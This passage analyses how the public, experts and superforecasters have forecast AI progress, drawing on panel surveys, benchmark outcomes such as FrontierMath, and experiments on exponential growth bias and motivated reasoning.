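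When people say how many years away a milestone is, the same answer in different years implies different dates. If they say five years in 2023 and again in 2024, their expected date has moved from 2028 to 2029. To keep the same date, they would have to subtract a year from their answer every year, which someone who gives a vague round number is unlikely to do. A public that always says "about five years" isn't learning from events, even if its answer is right one year.

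Each survey also had different respondents, so a change in the median may come from a change in who answered. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other survey panels, and to 1,510 on Prolific, an online platform popular with researchers. In the Ipsos sample, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific. The samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even after weighting to match the census. If the samples had come from different years, these differences could have been mistaken for a change in public opinion.

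A survey's median date can shift when its sample changes, even if nobody revises a forecast. In the same survey, 29% of the Ipsos sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 64% on Prolific. Suppose everyone who has done so expects some milestone in 2030 and everyone else expects it in 2060. The median would be 2060 in the Ipsos sample and 2030 on Prolific. Switching from Ipsos to Prolific would therefore make the public's expected date appear to move 30 years earlier.

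People who don't answer can have the same effect. In the Ipsos sample, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it wasn't and 40% weren't sure. If some of the unsure people later guess early dates, the median will fall even though nobody who had already given a date has changed it.

An average forecast can stay the same even when many people change their minds. Researchers can detect this only by asking the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues did this with AI researchers, and believed they were the first to do it for AI forecasts. In two separate samples, the forecast date for an even chance of human-level AI hardly moved, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 survey. But among 49 researchers who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076.

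With only 49 people, the 14-year shift could be due to chance, and those who reply to a second survey may be unusual. The separate samples were also given different definitions of the milestone. In 2016, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but in 2019 they had to beat the median worker at more than 90% of tasks, which is easier and should happen sooner. If the new sample put the easier milestone in 2060, it might have put the original one later, which would fit the answers of the 49.

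The same researchers' forecasts for narrower milestones changed a lot. In 2016, they gave an even chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, they gave an even chance that it would happen by 2034. After a few years of rapid progress with language, the field had become much more optimistic about writing, but not about AI as a whole. Members of the public might revise their judgments in the same way, so that someone impressed by a chatbot expects AI novelists sooner but doesn't expect robot plumbers any sooner.

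The best evidence on how individuals revised their views as AI advanced in 2025 and 2026 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. The panel answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' by 0.20, and the public's by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

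Individual estimates changed a good deal more than these averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by as much. Members of the public may also have moved in both directions, with their changes largely cancelling out.

Leaving a forecast unchanged isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who had expected rapid progress had no reason to revise their forecasts when it came. But many people say they hadn't expected it. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) describes a YouGov poll in which 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, the same share as in the Quinnipiac poll two months earlier. The YouGov poll and the panel surveyed different people, and the panel judged AI's importance in 2040, not its speed. Still,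 the two results suggest that people can notice they underestimated the pace of AI and hardly change their long-term expectations of it.

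## Forecast panels: public predictions compared with what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many short-range forecasts, and some can now be scored because the years they cover are over. The earliest come from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 experts and superforecasters, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

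### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

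| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50%.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

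The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups' scores were nearly identical.

The same people erred in both directions, which is evidence against the idea that people always underestimate technological progress. The results don't rule out exponential growth bias, because that bias lowers forecasts only for quantities that grow exponentially, and carbon capture hardly grew. But a simpler explanation for both errors is that people with only rough knowledge make guesses closer to the middle.

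The kind of question may also affect how accurate forecasts are. An AI company can raise a test score by releasing a better model, but capturing more carbon dioxide requires first paying for and building large machines. The forecasters may have understood the science in both fields but misjudged how long construction takes.

Better language models raised the scores on all the AI tests together, so the four surprising AI results are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

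The tournament also had a comparison group of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks with unusual weapons, and people lost points for giving these too high a probability. The low score therefore doesn't show that the public underestimated AI more than the others did. Someone who expected both rapid AI progress and a nuclear attack could have scored badly overall despite being right about AI.

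The public's probabilities also depended heavily on how the survey asked for them. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member wrote that the size of this effect had surprised the team.

Even the superforecasters and experts, as individuals, didn't beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to continue the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly, but a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate on the AI tests.

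The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. Surveys usually report the public's median answer too, so they probably overstate how well the average person forecasts.

### Who the public panelists are

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks five or six new questions about AI roughly every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute recruited public members by inviting about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, some of which lasted weeks. It invited them through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take part in research for pay. To balance the sample, it then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people who had not gone beyond high school, and it weighted the answers to match the US population. About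 1,400 people took part in the first three surveys, and the second received 1,022 public responses.

The institute pays members of the public $8 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and experts about $167, plus prizes for accuracy. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters.

These forecasters are not typical members of the public, because they have practice at forecasting and each question comes with an explanation and recent data. A typical person would probably do worse. Still, the public's answers don't seem to result from carelessness. When the institute compared members who had been accurate in other studies with members who had been inaccurate, neither group consistently expected more AI progress.

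*Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. The differences were sometimes small or depended on the date. For example, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, while the experts expected 1.6%. For 2040, the public expected 15% and the experts 25%. These forecasts imply that the share would grow by about 15% a year according to the public and about 24% according to the experts.

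The public sometimes expects fast growth. Driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 12%, which would require growth of almost 90% a year for six years. The experts forecast 20% and the superforecasters 8%, so the public will have been too optimistic if the superforecasters are right.

### Forecasts of a mathematics test

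The clearest results so far come from FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of unpublished problems that take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. LEAP asked for predictions of the best score any AI would have achieved by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a scorecard by a writer who is also one of LEAP's forecasters.

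| Best score by the end of | Public | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 40% |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |

AI passed the public's forecast for the end of 2027 two years early. Because the best score to date can't go down, the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are already too low. Only 6% of the public and 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

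The panelists also gave ranges that were supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the outcome. For 2030, the median range was 36% to 65% among the public and 52% to 93% among experts. The top of the experts' range almost reached the score that AI had achieved by September 2026, while the top of the public's range fell far short of it. The public was also more confident than the experts, since its range was narrower.

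The main error in these forecasts was an extreme form of trend damping rather than exponential growth bias, because they were below even a straight-line extrapolation. The best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, shortly before the survey. If it had kept rising by the same number of points per month, it would have reached 34% by the end of 2025 and 77% by the end of 2027. The public's median forecast for the end of 2027 was half that. Between those two dates, the public expected a gain of 5.5 points a year, about a quarter of the recent pace.

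It was reasonable to expect some slowdown, because much of the rise had come from a new kind of model that reasons through a problem before answering, and nobody could be sure that such a large gain would happen again. Many of the panelists with low forecasts, including experts, argued that the fastest progress was over and improvement would soon level off. Others thought AI companies would lose interest in mathematics or run out of good problems to train their models on.

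### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Todd, whose own forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, reports another mistake, which was treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. When progress multiplies at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Suppose a model scores 2% on a new test and its successor scores 4% a year later. A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will add two points a year. One who thinks in ratios will double the score each year, which works until the score approaches 100%. A third could apply the ratio to the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. The odds roughly double in the first year, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24. If they keep growing at that rate, the score follows an S-curve and never passes 100%.

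| Years after the first score | Adding 2 points | Doubling the score | Same growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | impossible | 60% |

The three methods differ by only two points after two years, but after five years the straight line gives less than a third of the S-curve's figure.

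The S-curve is sometimes less accurate than a straight line. Applied to FrontierMath's rise from 1% to 19%, the S-curve would have forecast 77% for the end of 2025 and the straight line 34%. The true score was 40%. For September 2026, the S-curve would have forecast 98% and the straight line 50%, and the true score was 94%. Anyone who compared the two methods in December 2025 would therefore have preferred the straight line, even though the S-curve was much more accurate nine months later.

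### Coding, time horizons, work and revenue

LEAP's experts also made forecasts that were far too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14% in the hardest category in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 had been 23%, well above the averages for the public, experts and superforecasters.

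Progress on this test looks more sudden than it was. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the hard category had just 15 problems at the time, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were still wrong, but the rise from 7% to 33% reflects only a few more solved problems, so it is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it appears.

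The public's forecast of METR's time horizon proved too low within weeks. The public had expected the horizon at 80% success to double from 1.5 to three hours by the end of 2026, and experts had forecast only slightly more. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours, which is close to what the existing trend implies. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate it would grow from 1.5 to about 5.8 hours by the end of December. This is only a rough check, because METR measured that doubling time at 50% success, but forecasters could have reached a figure well above three hours by extending the trend.

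AI use at work is a less clear case. Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had told its panelists that the share in September 2024 was 2%. A later revision of that estimate gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who said 4% therefore expected the share to double, but from the revised starting point it rose by only about 40%. They overestimated the growth, and their forecast was still too low because the starting figure they were given was too low.

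Even that comparison is uncertain, because the revised range for 2024, 1.6% to 6.6%, includes the 2025 figure, so the true share might hardly have changed. The public's median forecast for 2030 is 10% of work hours, and the experts' is 18%. If the 2025 figure is right, the share would have to grow by only 12% a year from then on to reach the public's forecast.

The underestimate was clearer for company revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (for example, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. LEAP also asked for forecasts of private investment in AI worldwide, which was about $130 billion in 2024. The median forecast for 2030 was $183 billion among the public and $260 billion among experts. The public's forecast amounts to growth of less than 6% a year,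 after a decade in which investment grew by an average of more than 30% a year.

### How fair the scorecard is

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been quite accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

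The scorecard's timing favours this conclusion. If a panelist says that AI will reach 50% on a test by 2030, the forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes 50%, but it can't be shown to be too high until 2030 is over. A scorecard made halfway through will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates even if the forecasters have no bias. One of Todd's forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high, but in October it was too early to mark it as wrong. The FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because their deadline had passed. They were too low, though by much less than the forecasts for later years.

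The choice of tests also makes underestimates more likely. Researchers usually design a new test so that current models fail most of it but have some chance of improving. Few people would ask a panel to forecast progress on a test where AI had not improved for ten years. A random selection of technologies would include many more that hardly change.

The results also depend on one another, because a better model can raise scores in mathematics and programming, extend the time horizon and bring in customers. Someone who was optimistic about AI for bad reasons would therefore have done well on all of these questions in 2025 and 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of Todd's forecasts lay halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but the forecasts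 were too low because the faster trend continued. They would have been too high if progress had slowed.

People who expect very rapid progress can also predict it too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored *AI 2027*, their own detailed scenario in which AI soon becomes superhuman. In February they estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

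People who follow AI closely seem to forecast it better, but mostly because they have newer facts. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, reports on 421 people who answered a forecasting survey after seeing it on X or in the AI Digest newsletter. They were far from typical, since 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

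| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

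The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, largely because OpenAI announced a new result during the survey. Its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast made before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had passed it a year early. Even these enthusiasts had badly underestimated progress. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures.

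The forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three, and they predicted society's reaction less accurately than test scores. Some had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to make technology a major public issue by the end of 2025.

The public and the experts gave AI only about a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and in November it helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 is harder to defend. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a mathematics problem of that kind was about 2054.

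### Whether rapid AI progress means rapid economic growth

A person could underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about how much it will change the economy. To separate these judgments, researchers can ask for conditional forecasts, which state what someone expects if a particular thing happens. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three levels that AI might reach by 2030 and asked forecasters how likely each was and how the American economy would do under each. According to the summary *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the forecasters were 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

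| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Typical forecast for economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Almost no change |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driving anywhere a person can | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher |
| Rapid | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks | About 3.5% to 4% a year |

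The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance and slow progress a 38.6% chance. The public and the AI specialists gave rapid progress a slightly higher chance than the economists did, and the superforecasters gave it a lower one.

LEAP had found the same order with an earlier question about similar scenarios. The public's average for rapid progress was 26%, the experts' 23% and the superforecasters' 14%. The institute first presented these figures as probabilities, but corrected its wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked what share of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. A predicted share is different from a probability, because someone who is certain that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most will.

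In LEAP's first survey, the public thought rapid AI progress was slightly more likely than the experts did, but expected AI to matter less. The public gave a 43% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as electricity or the car, compared with 63% for the experts. For an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, the figures were 22% and 32%. Many members of the public may think that AI will soon be extremely capable without changing most people's lives very much.

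Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 came more from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how fast AI would improve. Two experts who both expect rapid progress can therefore give very different economic forecasts. One may think that laws, habits and a shortage of electricity will hold AI back, while the other thinks that AI will find ways around them.

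The median unconditional forecast in each of the five groups was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts. A forecast this close to the usual one can still include a real chance of a boom. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect growth of 4% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall forecast should then be 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 2% = 2.5%.

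An economy that grows 4% a year for 20 years reaches 2.2 times its original size, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year, which makes it about a third larger. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall to AI, the equivalent of around 10 million jobs.

Researchers will be able to score only the conditional forecasts for the scenario that comes true. If progress is moderate, nobody will find out whether 4% was a good forecast for rapid progress. AI progress may not fit any scenario well. By late 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which few people would expect of the mere assistant in the slow scenario. But driverless taxis still ran only in certain cities, while in the moderate scenario they can go anywhere that a person can drive. Karger and colleagues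 anticipated uneven progress and asked people to choose the best overall match, so the eventual score will depend partly on how people weigh progress in mathematics against progress in driverless taxis.

So far, economic forecasts have been more accurate than forecasts of what AI can do. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and Todd sees none. But the economy usually grows at about the same rate each year, so a person who had never heard of AI would have made the same forecast. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change also did well on most questions but would have failed on those about AI. The expectation of normal growth will face a harder test if companies begin to give large amounts of work to the systems that did so well on FrontierMath.

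## Experiments that show people what their own estimates imply

The public's two median forecasts of METR's time horizon in spring 2026 implied that its growth would slow abruptly after December. Nobody showed the respondents this implication, so we don't know which answer they would have changed. In an implication test, the researcher asks a person for some estimates, calculates what those estimates imply and asks whether the person accepts the result.

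Meikle used such a test to study motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence to reach the conclusion one prefers. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), he says that someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer might put it at only 20% because they feel healthy and don't want to get the disease. Meikle expected people to treat AI the same way, accepting that computers improve quickly but refusing to believe the unpleasant consequences.

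### Computers against humans and chimpanzees

In the fourth of the dissertation's six studies, Meikle asked 802 Americans on Mechanical Turk to compare the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees. The instructions defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Participants chose which was more intelligent, and whether by a factor of 100, 1,000 or 1 million. Then they chose whether computers' intelligence grows by 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% each year. Finally, they saw what their two answers implied for 50 years in the future and rated their agreement with that result from 1 to 7.

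Suppose someone says that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. In 50 years, computers would improve by a factor of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 638 million. Since they start at a thousandth of the human level, they would then be about 638,000 times more intelligent than humans, which Meikle rounded to 600,000. Other answers give very different results.

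| Growth rate chosen | If humans start 1,000 times ahead | If humans start 1 million times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Humans still 608 times ahead | Humans still 608,000 times ahead |
| 25% | Computers 70 times ahead | Humans still 14 times ahead |
| 50% | Computers 638,000 times ahead | Computers 638 times ahead |
| 100% | Computers 1.1 trillion times ahead | Computers 1.1 billion times ahead |
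| 250% | Computers 1.6 trillion trillion times ahead | Computers 1.6 billion trillion times ahead |

Some of these results are not bad news for humans. Meikle expected the most resistance from people who chose 50% or more, and they provide the cleaner test because at those rates computers finish more than 600 times ahead from every available starting point. The next table shows the average agreement. Meikle gives the first two rows, and the third is estimated from them, assuming the human and chimpanzee groups were about the same size.

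| Participants | Human version | Chimpanzee version |
|---|---|---|
| All 802 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| The 318 who chose 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 |
| The 484 who chose 1% or 25% | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

Both gaps that Meikle tested were statistically significant, and he concluded that people accept assumptions about progress but reject the unpleasant consequences. "Reject" is too strong, because every average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people leaned slightly towards agreeing even that computers would leave humans far behind. The gaps are also small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who read about chimpanzees would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, or 60% among those who chose fast growth.

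The human group doesn't seem to have resisted the startling results either. Its members gave about the same rating, 4.3, to the consequences of fast and slow growth. In the chimpanzee group, agreement rose from about 4.3 with slow growth to 4.9 with fast growth. This comparison is only a hint, because people who choose different rates may differ in other ways. But it suggests that the chimpanzee result was unusually easy to accept, which isn't quite what Meikle had predicted.

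The chimpanzee version may have been easy to accept because many people already thought computers were cleverer than chimpanzees. Suppose someone believes humans are 1,000 times ahead of computers and computers are 100 times ahead of chimpanzees. At 50% growth, to agree with the human version, this person has to accept that computers will overtake humans. To agree with the chimpanzee version, they only have to accept that computers will extend their lead, though to 64 billion times. A person who is sure of the direction but vague about the numbers would agree more with the statement about chimpanzees, whatever they hoped would happen. Meikle doesn't report how the two groups answered the question about the starting point, so nobody can check how much of the gap this explains.

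The larger gap among the 318 may also be biased, because they chose their growth rate after the first question had made them think about humans or chimpanzees, which could have affected their choice. If thinking about machines overtaking humans led uneasy people to pick 1% or 25%, only relaxed people would be left among the fast-growth choosers in the human group, and the gap would be too small. Other effects on the choice could make it too large. A researcher could avoid this by asking everyone for a growth rate before assigning them to the human or chimpanzee question.

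The fixed answer choices also kept people from giving their exact estimates. Someone who thinks computers improve by 40% a year would have had to choose between 25% and 50%, and 50% is closer. At 40%, computers that start 1,000 times behind end up about 20,000 times ahead, but the result shown for 50% would have been more than 30 times that. There was also no option to say that humans and computers were about equal.

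More importantly, participants said only how much more intelligent computers become each year, and the calculation assumed that this rate would hold for 50 years. The text on the screen mentioned a different assumption, that humans wouldn't become much more intelligent in the meantime. Suppose a participant expects 50% growth a year for ten years and 10% for the next 40. Computers that start out 1,000 times less intelligent than humans would then end up only 2.6 times as intelligent. This participant could reject the figure of 600,000 without contradicting their answers.

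Meikle didn't ask anyone to revise an estimate, so a low agreement rating doesn't show whether the person thought 50% was too high, thought the starting point was wrong, or stood by both and still rejected the conclusion.

### Pleasant and unpleasant futures

Meikle's fifth study compared good and bad consequences more directly. Each of 639 people read four predictions, wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if each one came true, and rated their agreement on the same scale. One group saw only the predictions. For the other two groups, Meikle added a pleasant or an unpleasant ending.

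| Prediction | Pleasant ending | Unpleasant ending |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, machines can do most of the tasks that people can do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
| By 2040, every car on the road drives itself | Passengers can sleep, eat or watch films | The law no longer lets people drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than people in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern people |
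| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with people | Robots keep lonely people company | Robots partly replace human friends |

Average agreement was 4.16 without an ending and about the same (4.15) with the pleasant endings, but the unpleasant endings lowered it to 3.66. People's general optimism made no significant difference.

Each scenario's ending is a further prediction, which people can doubt while accepting the technology. Someone might give machines a 60% chance of being able to do most tasks by 2060, and think that if this happened, there would be a 50% chance of mass unemployment and an 80% chance that people would be free to pursue their passions. Even without wishful thinking, they should give the unpleasant scenario a probability of 30% and the pleasant one 48%. Many economists would doubt the prediction of mass unemployment for professional reasons.

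Some of the endings are much less certain than others. Once a car drives itself, the passenger can sleep in it, but a ban on human drivers needs a new law. The fairest pair is the one about robot friends. The unpleasant version is that robots replace human friends "to some degree", and a robot that keeps a lonely person company has arguably begun to do that. If people had resisted that ending as much as the ban on driving, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation, but Meikle averaged the four ratings, so the two can't be compared.

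The pleasant endings' lack of effect is also hard to interpret. A prediction with a consequence attached can't be more probable than the prediction alone, so careful people should have rated the pleasant versions lower than the plain ones. Perhaps they were both careful and hopeful, and the two effects cancelled. Or perhaps people dislike bad news but aren't drawn to good news. A researcher could test these explanations by asking about the technology first and then the consequence, as in conditional economic forecasts.

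### The year machines reach every job

The sixth study, with 909 people, varied both the growth rate and whether the consequences were good or bad. Participants read that machines would either help workers or replace them. The machines would affect 50,000 of America's 125 million jobs by 2018, and the number would then rise every year by 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. After some writing exercises, participants rated a statement that machines would reach essentially all jobs by a certain year, bringing either prosperity and time for hobbies or poverty and no time for them.

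Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant future and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. This is the largest gap in the three experiments, but the two groups were judging different events. A machine that helps with a job can be much less capable than one that replaces the worker, so a nurse might find it easier to believe that computers will assist every nurse than that robots will replace nurses. Participants had also just spent three minutes writing about the benefits or the harms of such a world, so they had reasons on one side fresh in mind.

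The growth rates have a problem too, because each came with its own target year.

| Yearly increase | Year in the statement | Year the increase gives | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 jobs | 4516 | 4517 | 3.99 |
| 10% | 2101 | 2101 | 3.76 |
| 50% | 2055 | 2038 | 3.63 |

The 2055 date for 50% annual growth is wrong. Going from 50,000 jobs to 125 million is a 2,500-fold increase. At 50% a year, that takes ln 2,500 / ln 1.5, or 19.3 years, so machines would reach every job during 2038. By 2055, the same growth would give 164 billion jobs, about 1,300 times as many as there were. Machines would reach every job in 2055 if growth were 24% a year.

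The instructions for the two percentage versions contain another mistake. In the 50% version, the number of jobs is 75,000 in 2019 and rises "by another" 112,500 in 2020. The correct total for 2020 is 112,500, but the wording implies 187,500, or 150% growth. The 10% version has the same mistake. Anyone who read closely would have had good reason to distrust the figures.

These errors don't affect the comparison between pleasant and unpleasant futures, because both used the same numbers. They do weaken Meikle's conclusion that people resist the consequences of fast growth more than those of slow growth. Even without the errors, it is sensible to think machines are more likely to reach every job by the year 4516 than by 2055, since that allows almost 2,500 more years for it to happen. Agreement fell surprisingly little, by about a third of a point, which suggests that participants paid more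 attention to the kind of future than to its date.

Meikle also predicted that people would find fast growth especially hard to accept when it led somewhere unpleasant, but the results didn't show this. He suggests that the sample may have been too small, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. With about 150 people in each of the six groups, the experiment had a good chance of detecting such an effect only if the unpleasant ending lowered agreement by about 0.8 points more under fast growth than under slow growth. That is larger than the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant futures. The study therefore provides no evidence that exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning make each other worse, but it doesn't rule this out.

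In the fifth and sixth studies, Meikle supplied the predictions and the growth rates. Only the experiment with humans and chimpanzees showed people what their own answers implied.

### The article of 2024

*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 journal article by Meikle and Bonner with nearly the same title as the dissertation, reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas, where Meikle now teaches, the experiments found that people underestimate what AI can do because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject unpleasant consequences even when they chose the growth rate themselves. Meikle's explanation is that most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than humans, "therefore, we think it's not going to happen."

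The article is much narrower than the dissertation, which had six studies and more than 3,400 participants. Its participants were also asked a new question, which was how positive they feel about a future in which AIs are as intelligent as humans in 20 years' time. In the dissertation, Meikle assumed that people would dislike being overtaken by computers but didn't measure whether they did, and some people would welcome it. If the people who dread such a future are also the ones who call it unlikely, that is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference between humans and chimpanzees.

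It still wouldn't be proof, because someone who knows a lot about AI might be both more relaxed about it and more confident that it will improve, in which case knowledge would explain both answers. How people feel about a future is also different from how likely they think it is, since a person can dread cancer and still estimate the risk correctly. The university's account gives the direction of the results but no averages, so the dissertation remains the better guide to the size of the effect.

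That account also contains an error that illustrates how badly intuition handles growth. Meikle asks whether a person would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, which he puts at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times more.

### Reasons to disagree with one's own result

Meikle's explanation is not the only one that fits the ratings he collected. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe the general difficulty in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. People usually want to be right, but they may also want a certain conclusion to be true. To show that this second wish has distorted a judgment, a researcher has to know what an undistorted judgment would look like, which is possible for a bank balance but not for how intelligent computers will be in 50 years.

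Hutmacher and colleagues also note that many researchers think people resist a conclusion most when it threatens something central to their idea of who they are. A coffee drinker may resist the claim that coffee is unhealthy partly because drinking it is part of their identity. On this view, the prospect of cleverer machines should trouble a chess teacher or a translator more than someone who takes no particular pride in their intelligence, and the gap between the human and chimpanzee versions should also differ between them. Meikle didn't study personality in these experiments but planned to do so later.

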